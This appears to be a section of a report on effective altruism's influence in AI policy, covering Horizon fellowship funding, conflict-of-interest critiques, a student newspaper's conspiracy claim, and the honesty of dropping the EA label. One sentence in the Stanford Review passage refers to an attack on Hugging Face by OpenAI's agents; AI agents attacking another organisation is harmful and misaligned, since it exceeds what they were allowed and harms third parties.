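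Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he had run the project independently from the start, with a hands-off funder. Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their host offices set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy results. He said fellows had worked on varied subjects, including auditing AI tools for equity and Russian biotechnology, and one had helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, much less than technology companies pay.

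*Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on EA's forum, says the Politico article makes the movement sound sinister. A commenter thought the article still raised a real question about whether EA funders' strategy of working inside AI companies creates problems.

Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticized Horizon on different grounds. It pointed to fellows who had worked on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many EA members support. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced a bill on chip sales. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it, so the connection is unconfirmed. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology.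 It had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against EA's more apocalyptic arguments.

The critics disagree about whom Horizon serves. Politico's sources suspected it of helping AI companies avoid regulation, while the Examiner suspected it of promoting restrictions that chipmakers dislike. The complaint from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight applies either way. He sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to whoever pays them. This conflict can exist even if nobody behaves badly. Horizon's rules prevent donors from ordering a result, but they don't need to if enough applicants already agree with them. Listing the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* on EA's opportunities board will attract such applicants, although Horizon also recruits through ordinary channels such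 as a job board at Rutgers.

Horizon's defence is weaker on funding. Zwetsloot said Horizon needed a wide range of donors, and it has some. But according to the Washington Examiner, a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what it had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

Privately funded fellows are not new in Congress. TechCongress, which a former congressional staff member founded on the model of a programme for health professionals, has placed 140 technologists in Congress, and about two-thirds later moved into public service or nonprofits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page seeking donations for Horizon, says every fellow who had finished by the time of writing stayed in policy or public service. These figures suggest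 that such schemes can keep people in government, but they don't show that Horizon's fellows are more committed, because the groups differ in size and age.

Congress also needs the help. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes staff who have been told to do something about AI but don't know what to do. Closing Horizon would leave them relying more on briefings from companies, and Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in a year. It would be better for each host office to publish who pays its fellows and what they work on.

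### The Stanford Review's accusation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further and claimed that EA members had carried out a plan to win support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. According to the paper, they used the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to make people more receptive to Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace.

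Some of the personal ties are real. Transformer, which is not hostile to the field, reports that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and that the centre's founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Other links are weak. The Review repeatedly treats an account on EA's public forum as a sign of membership, though EA's critics post there too. In describing one organiser, it mentions that Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million from FTX's fund, but by the Review's own dates he worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, well after FTX had collapsed.

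The evidence of planning is mostly the timing of events. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, and sympathetic accounts quickly shared the news. This shows that he had spoken to a journalist beforehand, as people who resign in public often do, and perhaps to allies, but not that anyone coordinated the rest. The Review cites no message or plan connecting the events, and people who share a fear tend to react to the same incident without instructions. The Review also concedes that the slowdown might reduce existential risk.

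The article is therefore good evidence of how opponents see EA, but not of a conspiracy. It also shows why changing a name offers limited protection. Few of the organisations it attacks use the words "effective altruism", but the Review identified them from their donors and their staff's earlier jobs.

### Is it honest to drop the label?

The AI safety label could be more honest than the EA one. Zabel felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA in general while expecting them to end up working on one problem. A student who joins an AI safety club knows from its name what she will read about, and if she can do the work without believing in EA, she doesn't need to hear about it first.

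The answer changes when the hidden connection would affect someone's decision. A student may not care who bought the pizza at a reading group, but a senator choosing an adviser on AI law probably cares who pays the adviser, and so do the senator's voters. Irreplaceable, a campaign recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges, is harder to defend. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign pays organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors, although one of its strategists also works at the Center for AI Safety. Protos is unfair to bring up FTX's criminals without showing that they have anything to do with the campaign, but it is reasonable to ask who is paying for a movement that calls itself grassroots.

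Some employers still screen job applicants for familiarity with the EA and AI safety community. An organisation that does this but has stopped using the EA name should tell applicants that it looks for this familiarity.
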